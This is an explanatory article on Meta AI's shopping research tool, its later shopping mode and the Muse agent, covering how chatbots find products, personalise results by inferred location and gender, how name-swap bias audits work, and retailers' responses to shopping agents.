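# Meta AI's shopping research tool and how to judge its recommendations

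## What Meta tested in March 2026 and what followed

Meta's shopping research tool is an experimental feature of Meta AI, the general-purpose chatbot that Meta Platforms offers on the web, in its own app and inside Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In early March 2026, some users in the United States could describe something they wanted to buy, and the chatbot would answer with a row of products, each with a price and a link to a shop, and short reasons for its picks. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini already had similar features.

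Meta has published very little about the test, but more about shopping mode, a feature it announced for Meta AI on 8 April 2026, and Muse, a personal agent from September 2026 that can browse shops for its user. Muse is a separate product from Muse Spark, the language model (the part of a chatbot that produces the text) that has powered Meta AI since April.

### The March test

Almost everything the public knows about the test comes from one Bloomberg report, which several outlets reprinted. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Tests AI Shopping Research Tool to Rival ChatGPT, Gemini* carries the text, including the credit for a screenshot that Bloomberg took on 2 March 2026. Other outlets were summarising the report by 3 March, and The Star's *Meta tests AI shopping research tool to rival ChatGPT, Gemini* (2026) carried the same text on 5 March. The number of articles about the test therefore overstates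 the number of independent sources.

Bloomberg wrote that Meta was rolling the feature out to some US users of Meta AI on the web. Engadget's *Meta starts testing its AI shopping assistant* specified desktop browsers and said that users with access saw a "Shopping research" button in the text box. The reprinted Bloomberg text does not mention the button, so Engadget may have taken that detail from the screenshot. Nobody reported how many people had access or how Meta chose them.

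The chatbot answered a request with a product carousel, a row of product cards that the user can scroll through. Each card had a picture and a caption giving the brand, the price and the website that sold the product. The chatbot also briefly explained its recommendations in bullet points, though it is not quite clear whether each product got its own. Ticong (2026), in *Meta Tests AI Shopping Feature in Chatbot for US Users*, took the bullets to explain why each item "made the cut", but Bloomberg's wording would also fit one explanation for the whole selection. The difference matters a little to anyone checking the tool, because a shopper can compare a reason given for one jacket with that jacket's page, while a general remark about the selection gives them much less to check.

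Users could not pay inside the chat, so they followed a link to buy the product on the merchant's site. Online retailers call this step a click-out.

Bloomberg's reporter also tried the tool, and the report describes one request, for puffer jackets. Meta AI's reply referred to the reporter's location in New York and offered women's jackets, apparently because it had inferred a gender from the reporter's name. Engadget wrote that the jackets came from shops that ship to New York, but the reprinted report does not say this. One request shows that the tool could tailor results in this way, but not how often it did. Bloomberg did not report whether the prices on the cards matched those in the shops, or whether the jackets were any good.

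A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing the tool but declined to share further details. The spokesperson did not answer a question about referral commissions (fees a merchant pays to whoever sent it a buyer) and would not comment on whether Meta AI favours brands that already advertise with Meta. Bloomberg found a hint about where the products came from in a January earnings call, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of shopping tools that would draw on "the businesses in our catalog".

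Only the test's existence was confirmed. Bloomberg also observed what the screen looked like and one example of what the tool did. It was still unknown which language model the tool used, which merchants could appear, and why one jacket ranked above another.

Meta began its test a few months after several competitors had released AI shopping tools. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which lets people buy inside ChatGPT, in late September 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta tests AI shopping tool in bid to compete with OpenAI*. It added a free tool for making gift-buying guides on 24 November, according to Soper and Day's *Sorry, mom. The shopping bots suggested a bathrobe for Christmas* (2025). Google brought shopping features to the Gemini app for the same holiday season, according to its article *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*. The AI search company Perplexity also relaunched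 its shopping tool that autumn. The delay may not have hurt Meta much, because only 2% of US digital buyers in a September 2025 survey by EMARKETER and CivicScience said they started their product searches with an AI assistant or chatbot.

### What TestingCatalog found in the code

The one other direct look at the tool is TestingCatalog's *Meta starts testing AI Shopping features in Meta AI assistant*, which describes an inspection of recent versions of the Meta AI website's software. These versions may contain features that Meta has not switched on for users. The article has no date, but it treats the January earnings call as recent, and other outlets were repeating its findings by 3 March, so it appeared in the same few weeks as Bloomberg's report or slightly before.

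Much of TestingCatalog's account agrees with Bloomberg's. A dedicated shopping option on the site became available to US visitors, and results appeared as a carousel of cards. TestingCatalog adds that shopping prompts triggered a product search, with its progress shown in real time. Clicking a product opened a side panel with a description, more images and what looked like options for a quick purchase. The buy button and final checkout did not work in that build.

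The locked button fits Bloomberg's finding that there was no checkout, and it suggests that someone at Meta had at least started designing one. But one outlet's look at unfinished software can't show what Meta had decided to do, since companies build many controls that they never release.

TestingCatalog also reported that Meta was routing some Meta AI search queries through Gemini 3 models from Google, one of the rivals whose shopping features Meta was trying to match. The outlet did not say whether those queries included shopping requests or how it knew about the routing. It expected Meta to release its own model, codenamed Avocado, in the first half of 2026, but left open whether the finished shopping feature would run on that model alone or on several. If the report is right, a user in March could not be sure that a Meta model had picked the products.

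### Shopping mode

Five weeks later, on 8 April, Meta published *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which presented the company's new language model and a redesigned Meta AI that lets users choose between modes depending on the task. One of these, shopping mode, began to roll out in the United States in the Meta AI app and on the Meta AI website.

Meta pitched shopping mode as a source of ideas about what to wear, how to style a room or what to buy for someone. The mode draws on posts in Meta's own apps, especially from creators and communities the user already follows. Retail TouchPoints' *Meta Debuts Revamped AI Model that Draws on its Social Media Prowess* (2026) added that shopping mode could also show product listings that businesses had uploaded to Meta for advertising. Bloomberg's description of the March tool had a different emphasis. It said the tool showed brand, price, website and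 reasons, but did not say that anything in the answer came from Instagram. The release notes for the new iPhone app, which TechDevNotes' *Meta AI has a new look and new capabilities* reproduces, describe the purpose more plainly as "Find, compare, and shop products".

Meta extended the mode on 12 May. It could now search nearby listings on Facebook Marketplace, where people sell used goods to one another, together with products from across the internet. A map showed where each item was, and users could narrow the results by price, style or distance. They could also type @ and the name of a brand or creator to browse that account's public content, and scroll through products in a grid.

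The Marketplace listings are probably the most important of these changes for judging the results. A shop usually has many identical copies of a new jacket, but a used jacket is a single item in a particular condition, and it becomes unavailable once someone else buys it. A sound recommendation for a used item can therefore become useless within an hour.

It is less clear how far shopping mode spread beyond the app and the website. In *Meta introduces new shopping upgrades under AI model Muse Spark*, Choudhary (2026) wrote on 16 April that it would reach Instagram and Facebook within weeks, and that Instagram users would find it beside the search bar on the explore page. In the May update, Meta announced that Muse Spark was starting to arrive in Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads, including in search bars and group chats. But Meta did not say that shopping mode was arriving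 too, and an app can use a model without offering every feature built on it.

Meta does not say that shopping mode grew out of the March test. It does not mention the test in its April announcement or May update, and the two trade reports on shopping mode, by Choudhary and Retail TouchPoints, do not link them either. The link is an inference, but a fairly good one, because both features appeared on the same website, in the same country, within five weeks, after Zuckerberg had told investors that shopping tools were coming. The only evidence against it is the new label and the heavier use of social content, both of which a company might easily change between a test and a launch.

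Even if the tool tested in March and shopping mode are one project, we can't assume that details of one apply to the other. The tool guessed a gender from a name in March, which doesn't prove that shopping mode does so. Shopping mode uses creators' posts, but the puffer jackets may have come from elsewhere. The comparison is even less certain because Muse Spark became the model behind Meta AI on 8 April, after Bloomberg had run its test.

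People can probably still use shopping mode in December 2026 in the Meta AI app and on the website, at least in the United States. The best evidence is Meta's help page on starting a chat, which lists "Shopping" next to the Instant and Thinking modes for both the app and the website and describes it as "a dedicated shopping concierge". Users reach it by clicking the name of the current mode and picking another. The page was still online on 24 October 2026, but it was marked as last updated 23 weeks earlier, in mid-May, and companies do leave old help pages online. There is no known report that Meta has withdrawn the mode. Meta warns on the same page that some features may be missing in some areas.

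Meta's newest shopping effort has a different name, Muse. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported the launch on 8 September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it has its own website and iPhone and Android versions, starting in the United States. In early December it reached Brazil, where it can search for and compare products on sites such as Shopee and Magazine Luiza, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Muse, a IA da Meta, terá acesso à Shopee e Magazine Luiza* (2026).

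### What a chatbot needs in order to shop

A language model produces text based on patterns in its training text, which stops at some date. It may well describe a real puffer jacket, but on its own it can't look up what the jacket costs today or whether any shop still has it. A chatbot gets around this by connecting the model to other software, called tools. The model writes a request, such as a search for hooded puffer jackets, and the tool runs it and returns the results as text. The model then writes its answer using those results as input, and other software turns the answer into cards with pictures and links.

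On the day Muse Spark came out, the programmer Simon Willison asked Meta AI which tools it had, and it gave him the names and descriptions of 16 (Willison, 2026, *Meta's new model is Muse Spark*). Several would be useful for shopping. One runs a web search, and another opens a page from the results. A third searches Instagram, Threads and Facebook posts from 2025 onwards, limited to those the user is allowed to see. A fourth searches "Meta's product catalog" and is "presumably", Willison writes, the tool behind the Shopping option.

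A chatbot's account of its own workings can be wrong, but Willison tried some of the tools, including the ones that run code and locate objects in images, and they behaved as described. He does not report trying the catalogue search. His list also comes from the new model in April, so it is better evidence about shopping mode than about the March test.

Any such system has to take a request through much the same steps, whatever its exact tools. For example, a shopper might ask for a puffer jacket, as in Bloomberg's example, but also want a hood and a price below $200.

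1. **Reading the request.** The system has to turn a sentence into requirements: a puffer jacket, with a hood, under $200. It may add things the shopper never typed, such as a city or a gender. Changing the results according to what the system knows or infers about the user is called personalisation.
2. **Finding products.** Candidates can come from web pages or from a catalogue, which is a store of product records. Merchants can supply those records through a product feed, a structured file or data connection with names, prices, stock and images.
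3. **Choosing among them.** A search may return hundreds of jackets, and few shoppers will scroll through hundreds of cards. Money can enter at this point, through a sponsored placement, which is a position in the results that a seller has paid for, or through the pull of a referral commission.
4. **Stating prices and reasons.** The price on the card and the claims in the bullets should be true of the product behind the link. One way to score the outcome is product accuracy, the share of recommended products that meet all the requirements the user stated. If the tool offers five jackets and one has no hood, its product accuracy is 80%.
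5. **Passing the shopper on.** This can be a click-out, as in the March test, or an in-chat checkout, where the shopper pays without leaving the chatbot. A shopping agent goes further and acts in the shop on the user's behalf, up to placing the order.

The shopper sees very little of this. They can usually catch a wrong price on a card by clicking the merchant's link, but a missing jacket is much harder to catch. If a good one at $150 never appears, the catalogue may not have contained it, or the system may have found it and ranked it too low to show. The carousel would look the same in both cases.

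## How the tool reads the request and the shopper

A shopping tool first has to determine whether someone wants to buy something. A person who asks "Why do puffer jackets go flat?" probably wants an explanation rather than a row of products. In the March test, users could show that they wanted to shop by clicking the "Shopping research" button that Engadget described, although TestingCatalog's account suggests that an ordinary shopping prompt could also start a product search.

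Without a button, the system has to judge from the words alone whether someone wants buying advice, and this is difficult. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to find requests for buying advice in two large collections of real chatbot conversations. They told it to risk missing some requests rather than flag the wrong messages. Human readers then checked 2,839 of the flagged messages and rejected about one in nine. The three readers disagreed on roughly a tenth of the messages they all labelled. A mistake at this stage does the shopper little harm, since they usually just get an unwanted row of products or a paragraph of text when they had hoped for products.

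The system then has to turn the sentence into search criteria. The example from the previous section, a puffer jacket with a hood for less than $200, contains a product type, a feature and a price limit. A language model can usually extract these, but it still has to interpret them, for example by determining whether the $200 includes delivery and whether a detachable hood counts. Some requirements are stricter than others. A shopper who writes "under $200" might be glad of an excellent jacket at $205, while one who asks for no animal products won't want a down jacket however good its reviews are. Meta has not published how its tool handles any of this.

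A chatbot's answers can depend on how a person writes as well as what they ask for. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, with prompts in minoritised English dialects (those whose speakers often face discrimination, such as African American English). Rufus gave these prompts lower-quality answers, and typos made the problem worse.

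Even a perfectly understood request leaves out most of what a shop assistant would want to know. The jacket shopper has not mentioned a size, a colour, men's or women's, or how cold it gets where they live. Such gaps are normal. The 117 product questions that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put to chatbots had a median length of eight words, though the researchers had removed the most specific ones. A system can ask for the missing details, guess them from what it knows about the user, or leave them open and show a mixture of products.

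### Asking and guessing

ChatGPT's shopping research, which OpenAI released in November 2025, relies heavily on asking the user questions. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes how it worked at launch. When someone typed a shopping question, ChatGPT suggested the feature, and the user tapped to accept (or picked it from a menu). It then asked about details such as the budget, the features that mattered and who the item was for. As it searched the web, it showed some of the products it found, and the user could mark them "Not interested" or "More like this" to redirect the search. After a few minutes it produced a buyer's guide with the top products, their main differences and the trade-offs.

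OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 mini for this work, partly so it could take in new requirements halfway through. For a simple task such as checking a price, the company recommended an ordinary ChatGPT answer.

ChatGPT also guesses. If the user has turned on memory, the tool can use information from earlier conversations. OpenAI's example is a laptop search that takes account of the user's interest in gaming. But the questions let the user correct a wrong guess before the guide appears.

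Meta AI seems to have answered immediately in the March test, since Bloomberg described a request followed by a carousel and mentioned no questions in between. Many people would rather look at jackets than answer questions about them, and they can always reply that they wanted something else. Answering immediately works less well when the shopper can't see that the system has guessed. Shoppers who wanted men's jackets will notice if they are shown women's, but if the system infers that they are well off and shows nothing below $300, they may conclude that this is what puffer jackets cost.

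Many chatbots now recommend products and ask a question in the same answer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that, among answers that named a product, 82% from ChatGPT, 94% from Gemini and 97% from AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google Search, included a question meant to narrow the choice. These were ordinary answers to users who had not logged in, whereas shopping research required an account.

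### The puffer jackets

Bloomberg asked the tool for puffer jackets, and it mentioned New York and showed a row of women's jackets. This is the best public example of a shopping tool guessing at details the shopper left out. According to Bloomberg's report, which Deccan Chronicle reprinted, the chatbot based its recommendations on what Meta already knew about the user's location and on the gender it inferred from the user's name.

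Bloomberg did not explain how it concluded that the tool chose women's jackets because of the name. That explanation is plausible, but the tool might also have gotten a gender from a linked Facebook or Instagram account, and one request isn't enough to tell which it used. Bloomberg also did not say whether the reporter wanted women's jackets.

Researchers call this implicit personalisation. *IP-Dialog* (2025) divides it into two steps. The system first infers the user attributes relevant to the request, then uses them to shape the answer. The division is useful because either step can fail on its own. A system may wrongly guess that the shopper is a woman, or it may be right about that but draw the wrong conclusions about what women buy.

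The guesses about location and gender were at least relevant to jackets. A location helps to rule out shops that don't deliver there, and New York winters are a reason to prefer a warm jacket. Gender is useful for choosing a jacket, though not a vacuum cleaner, because shops usually sort jackets into men's and women's, with different cuts and sizes. A correct guess saves the shopper from scrolling past many jackets that won't fit.

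The guess fails most clearly with gifts, because the account is in the buyer's name and the jacket is for someone else. Gift requests are hardly rare, and OpenAI's own sample requests include presents for a four-year-old niece who loves art and a father who loves fishing. A tool can handle a gift if the request mentions the recipient. If someone just types "find puffer jackets" in December, the request doesn't show whether the jacket is a gift, but the tool could find out by briefly asking who it's for.

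Names are also imperfect evidence about the buyer. Alex and Robin can be men's or women's names, Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States, and several people may share one account. Many women prefer men's jackets, and nonbinary shoppers may not want a tool to sort them into either group.

Stereotyping can do harm even when the guess about gender is right, for example if a woman who asks for a drill gets a row of small pink ones. Some evidence suggests that models reason badly about gender and products. *The LLM Wears Prada* (2025) tested how models guess shoppers' gender from their purchases. Google's Gemma 3 27B mistook one man for a woman because he had bought personal-care products. It called books gender-neutral in one explanation and a sign of a female buyer in another. The models guessed from purchases rather than names, but a shopping tool with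 access to a user's history could make the same kind of mistake.

A shopper can avoid most of these assumptions by writing "men's, size L" or "for my sister". A tool could help by stating its assumptions beside the results. Meta AI did mention New York, but Bloomberg did not report whether it told the user it had assumed a gender.

### What Meta may know and use

Meta can use far more than a shopper's name to guess about them. On the January earnings call, Zuckerberg promised products that would offer a "uniquely personal experience" based on people's history, interests, content and relationships, according to the Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle.

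Meta's privacy policies allow this. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, examined a revision that took effect on 16 December 2025. Under the revised policy, Meta may use information from across its products to personalise features, content and ads in "AI at Meta", its collective name for its generative AI features. The policy doesn't show that the March tool used anyone's Instagram history, and Bloomberg saw the tool use only location and gender.

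Information also flows from the chatbot to the rest of Meta's apps. In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*, Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts, reels and ads they see. Its example was a chat about hiking, which might lead to recommendations for hiking groups or ads for hiking boots. A request for puffer jackets could presumably lead to ads for them. Facebook's policy changed later that month. According to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), Facebook collects prompts, the AI's responses, actions the user requested and feedback.

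Meta said it does not show people ads based on conversations about their religious or political views, philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership. The list omits gender, age and income, so it does not protect against the inference in the puffer jacket case. Meta made this promise only about ads, not about posts and reels. Most shopping requests don't involve the listed topics, but some do, such as a request for a knee brace or a prayer mat.

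Meta combines information only across accounts that the user has added to the same Accounts Center, its shared settings page. If someone's WhatsApp account is not there, their chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp won't affect what they see on Instagram. The change applied in "most regions", and Meta hoped to extend it everywhere. In *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*, Nusca (2025) reported for Fortune that users can adjust their ads through Ads Preferences but can't opt out of having their AI chats used to personalize them.

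Meta made a different promise in September 2026 for Muse, its personal agent. It said Muse does not share users' conversations, or the data on the virtual computer where the agent runs, with Meta's ad systems. Users can also opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models. So Meta handles the same request for a jacket under different rules depending on whether a person asks Meta AI or Muse. Users have to take Meta's word for both sets of rules because they cannot see inside its ad systems.

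### Do names change what a model recommends?

Researchers have tested systems other than Meta's shopping research tool by changing one fact about the user and keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

Explicitly telling a model who the shopper is can greatly change its suggestions. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to recommend ten types of product to each of 15 groups, combining five racial groups and three genders. They collected 15 answers per group. Words such as "hair", "beard" and "balm" distinguished the suggestions for Black people, "facial", "tea" and "rice" those for Asian people, and "headphones" and "smartwatch" those for white people. After the researchers removed explicit references to race and gender, a simple classifier could still tell each of the other racial groups' answers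 from those for white people with an average accuracy of 98%. The average accuracy for gender was 70%.

This probably overstates what happens when someone shops. The prompt didn't include a product, so the model had little to go on except the group. The model also had to explain why that group would need each item, which is likely to encourage stereotypes. The word lists for men and women are of little use because the paper's text and table contradict each other about which words go with which gender.

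*Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real shopping. The researchers, who work at a company called Unusual, took eight requests, such as "best CRM software" (programs for keeping track of customers), and put a sentence about the buyer in front. The ten buyers included the founder of a one-person American business and a British bargain hunter. The researchers ran each combination ten times on two OpenAI configurations and one from Anthropic, but gave the Anthropic model only four of the requests.

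The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets of recommended brands. It is the number of brands in both sets divided by the number of distinct brands across the two, so it is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they share nothing. With the same buyer, the index averaged between 0.42 and 0.51, depending on the model. With different buyers, it fell to between 0.22 and 0.35. Market leaders mostly kept their places, while up to 75% of the mid-sized brands changed. Some of this variation is surely good service, since a one-person business and a large company need different software.

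A name gives a model much less information, and the effects look smaller. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 900 names from 30 cultures and scored how far models' answers presumed a culture. For questions about clothing, adding a name raised the score from 0.071 to 0.121, a large increase from a small base. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) varied a car buyer's name across 125 names and asked Jev, a model that returns ratings and choices instead of text, to recommend a price. The differences between ethnic groups and between men and women were small.

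Models may still respond to who is asking. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) put 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models. They signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement. Names produced little or no average difference between Black and white users, while dialect and plain statements often produced one, sometimes in opposite directions. None of these requests was about shopping, but the result suggests that testing a shopping tool only by changing a name could miss differences that other cues would reveal.

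### A name-swap test

Suppose an auditor opens two new Meta AI accounts in the same city, identical except that one is under the name Emily and the other Jack. The auditor asks for puffer jackets from each account and gets eight products each time, five of which appear in both lists. The two lists contain 8 + 8 − 5 = 11 different products, so the overlap is 5/11, or about 0.45.

Chatbots often give different answers to the same question from the same person, so an overlap of 0.45 doesn't prove that the name changed the recommendations. The auditor has to ask again from Emily's account, in a fresh chat, and compare Emily's lists with each other. If two of her lists also share about five products, the name has made no visible difference. If they usually share seven, the normal overlap is 7/9, or 0.78, and the drop to 0.45 needs an explanation.

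Ordinary variation can be very large. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each of their 117 questions three times, without logging in and with no chat history, so the answers could not be tailored to a personal profile. The average overlap between repeats was 0.178 for ChatGPT, 0.287 for Gemini and 0.421 for AI Overviews. At ChatGPT's average, two lists of eight products would share only two or three. An overlap of 0.45 between Emily and Jack would be above the average for all three systems. These averages are somewhat low because the researchers counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products, but the company SparkToro found similar instability in 2,961 runs. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* puts the chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI search would repeat a list of brands at less than 1 in 100.

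An overlap figure therefore has no fixed meaning. *HALF* (2025) reports overlaps of 0.48 to 0.54 between the lists Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 gave for a neutral prompt and those they gave when the prompt mentioned gender, ethnicity or age, and calls this stable. *Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) compares the books, films and games that six families of models recommended when one sentence about the user's gender, age or race changed. Most of the shifts lay between 0.40 and 0.98, on a scale where 0 means identical lists and 1 means nothing in common. How much of the shift the changed sentence caused depends on how much the lists differ when the same prompt is repeated.

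A reasonable version of the test would collect ten lists from each account, alternating between accounts so that changes in stock affect both equally. That gives 90 pairs of lists from the same account and 100 pairs with one list from each. If the overlap averages 0.60 within accounts and 0.45 between them, the gap is 0.15. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor can shuffle the labels "Emily" and "Jack" among the 20 lists many times and count how often the gap is at least that large. The auditor should also use several accounts per name and several names per gender. With only one account each, any other difference between the accounts would look like an effect of the name.

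Overlap also doesn't measure the direction of a change. Counting the women's jackets on each list would be more informative for puffer jackets, and comparing average prices would be more informative for a vacuum cleaner. Lists with no products need separate treatment, because a refusal counts as zero overlap and makes a system look more biased than it is. *HALF* had this problem with some of Meta's own Llama models.

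The test suits a tool that answers immediately. As *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) points out, nobody can replay a whole conversation under another name, because once the chatbot's first reply differs, the user might well have written something else next. ChatGPT's shopping research asks several questions before it shows products, so an auditor would have to script the answers in advance and hope that both accounts get the same questions.

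Even a well-run test measures only the effect of the name. Emily's new account lacks the friends, purchases and years of Instagram activity that a real user's account may have. Meta AI could recommend the same jackets to both test accounts and still treat real men and women differently because of what else Meta knows about them.

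## Where the products come from

To answer a request for a hooded puffer jacket under $200, a shopping tool needs the details of real jackets from a database, shop or web page.

Chatbot companies get these candidates mainly by searching their own catalogues, using feeds or live connections that merchants supply, or reading public web pages. These methods overlap, because many merchants' feeds end up in a chatbot company's catalogue. With a live connection, the merchant instead keeps its records and searches them each time the chatbot sends a request.

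| Source | Coverage | Freshness | Who controls what can appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own catalogue | Every merchant that has joined | Varies with how often each record changes | The chatbot company, within what merchants upload |
| A merchant's feed or live connection | One merchant's range, or the part it shares | Can be close to live | Mostly the merchant |
| Public web pages | Potentially any shop with a website | Current if the tool opens the page during the request, older if it uses a saved copy | The chatbot company, unless the shop blocks it |

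An out-of-date price can keep a suitable product out of the results. Suppose a shop cuts a jacket from $220 to $180 at noon, and an hour later someone asks for jackets under $200. If the shop sends its feed once a night, the catalogue still lists the jacket at $220, so a price filter removes it, and the shopper has no reason to suspect an old price. A live connection would return the $180 price. A tool that opened the shop's page would also find it, provided it read the new price and not the crossed-out one beside it.

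Feeds can be fast. Amazon accepts them from Feedonomics, Salsify and CedCommerce, which pass merchants' product data to other sites. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Opens Its Platform While Walmart Automates Its Warehouses*, once a merchant turns on the connection, it copies the merchant's stock, prices and product details to Amazon in real time, at no charge.

### Meta's catalogue and shopping mode's other sources

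Zuckerberg made his remark about Meta's catalogue on the earnings call of 28 January 2026, about five weeks before Bloomberg reported the test. He was describing future tools, which he said would help people find "just the right set of products" from the businesses in the catalogue.

Meta's catalogue system is much older than its chatbot. Businesses use it to store details of the products they advertise or sell on Facebook and Instagram. A typical record has a title, description, price, stock status, picture and link to the shop. A small seller can type these in, while a larger one can upload a spreadsheet, schedule a regular feed or connect the software that runs its online shop. Each business has its own catalogue, so Zuckerberg presumably meant all of them together.

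This way of filling the catalogue probably skews what it contains. A shop that advertises on Instagram has much more reason to upload its jackets than one that has never dealt with Meta, so the catalogue could lack an excellent jacket even if nobody at Meta decided to exclude it. (A later section covers whether advertisers also get better positions.) Some records will also be more current than others, since one merchant may update them every hour and another may forget about them for a month.

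Meta AI can probably search this catalogue now, judging by both Willison's list of its tools and Retail TouchPoints' report on shopping mode.

Shopping mode also uses posts by creators and brands, Facebook Marketplace and the wider web. A post is a much less complete source than a product record. If a creator wears a puffer jacket in a video, the post may not give its price or even its name, so the system has to identify the jacket and find a seller. Meta wrote in April that users should expect Reels, photos and posts inside Meta AI's answers, with credit to their creators. That credit would at least let shoppers see where an idea came from.

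The wider web is the least clearly described of these sources. In its May update, Meta promised "options from across the internet" but did not explain how the chatbot gets them. The chatbot might read shops' pages itself, or use another company's search engine or product data. Each method would leave out different shops, so shoppers have little idea of what is missing.

Meta did not disclose where the products in the March test came from. Each card named the website that sold the jacket, but that information could have come from a catalogue record, a merchant connection or an ordinary web page. The catalogue is the best guess, given Zuckerberg's remark. TestingCatalog reported that some Meta AI searches ran through Google's Gemini models, but this doesn't show where the products came from, because a company can connect a model to any product search it chooses.

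### Google's Shopping Graph and ChatGPT's feeds

Google's equivalent is the Shopping Graph, a database of product listings that supplies the shopping features in Gemini and Google Search. It combines feeds from merchants with information Google collects from the web, including reviews. In its November 2025 article on holiday shopping, Google said the database held more than 50 billion listings and that 2 billion of them were refreshed every hour.

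A listing is one offer of a product, so a jacket that comes in four colours at five shops could account for 20 listings. At two billion refreshes an hour, Google would need 25 hours to refresh all 50 billion listings once. It may well refresh some far more often than others, so a popular jacket could have a price from the last hour while an obscure one has a price from last week. A shopper could not tell from the average how old a particular price is. Even so, the Shopping Graph is very large, and Meta gave no comparable figure when it announced shopping mode.

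OpenAI at first put more emphasis on reading web pages. At launch, it said that ChatGPT's shopping research reads product pages on public retail sites and looks up prices, stock, reviews and specifications. This method can cover shops that have never made an arrangement with OpenAI, but only if they let OpenAI's software access their sites. It is also slow, which is one reason the buyer's guides took minutes to produce.

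To get more of its data from merchants, OpenAI announced an expansion of the Agentic Commerce Protocol in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (March 2026). The protocol is a shared set of technical rules for connecting shops to chatbots. Merchants can use it to send ChatGPT their product feeds and promotions, either directly or through companies such as Salesforce and Stripe. Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair had already joined. Merchants using Shopify's software didn't have to do anything, because Shopify's catalogue already supplied their products to ChatGPT.

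The Shopify connection probably expands coverage the most, because a small outdoor shop is unlikely to build a feed for each chatbot but may already use Shopify. OpenAI promised "more up-to-date" results but didn't say how often they would be refreshed. It also said the protocol would "over time" support local availability and delivery times, so a shopper who needed a jacket from a nearby store that afternoon could not yet rely on the feeds to find one.

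Feeds also give merchants more control over how their products appear, because merchants write the titles and descriptions and choose which products to send. If a jacket's record doesn't mention its hood, a tool that relies on the feed may miss the hood even if the photograph shows it. An independent review might mention it, which is a good reason for a tool to keep reading web pages even when it has feeds.

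### Amazon keeps Muse out

Shops can also refuse access altogether. By November 2025, Amazon, the largest online shop in the United States, had blocked several of OpenAI's crawlers (programs that visit web pages automatically). Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that Amazon first blocked the crawler that collects text for training OpenAI's models, then the one that fetches live pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question and the one that supplies OpenAI's search engine. According to OpenAI's economists, the last two helped answer around 50 million shopping-related queries a day.

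In September 2026 Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from shopping on its site, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (20 September 2026). Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant entirely. Meta turned down such requests, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026).

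Amazon's concerns may be genuine. Axios reported at Muse's launch that it runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. A customer who lets Muse use a shop account is therefore giving access to software on another company's computers. Walmart, which is much friendlier to agents, has described a similar problem. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) reports Walmart's explanation that agents have been signing in with customers' own credentials, so a household's order history doesn't show which purchases a person made and which the software made.

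But Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep Muse out. Bishop sees the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when an agent does the buying. Amazon's own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, can find products in other companies' shops, and Amazon would clearly prefer that people start with Alexa.

Amazon had already sued the AI company Perplexity over a similar product, the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported a temporary order in March 2026 that stopped Comet from making purchases on Amazon while the case continued. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) covers a later decision, issued in August by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on how the main US anti-hacking law applies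 to such tools.

The two products also work differently. According to WSGR Data Advisor, Comet runs on the user's own computer, sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Muse browses from Meta's cloud, so a ruling about one may not apply directly to the other.

Because of the block, Muse can't check current prices or stock on Amazon's site, even if the best jacket is sold there. The reports are about Muse, so they don't show that Amazon's products are missing from Meta AI's shopping mode.

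### How a request passes through Walmart's Gateway

PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes retailers deciding separately how, or whether, to let AI agents shop with them. On 21 October 2026, Walmart announced the Walmart Agent Gateway, a connection through which agents can shop at Walmart and its warehouse chain, Sam's Club, without clicking through a website designed for people. Walmart said that agents using the ordinary site could be slow, make errors and get stuck.

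The Gateway began as a trial for invited companies and developers. On 24 November, Walmart announced in a release carried by Targeted News Service that customers could use Muse to shop its Black Friday deals. PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) confirms that this service runs through the Gateway.

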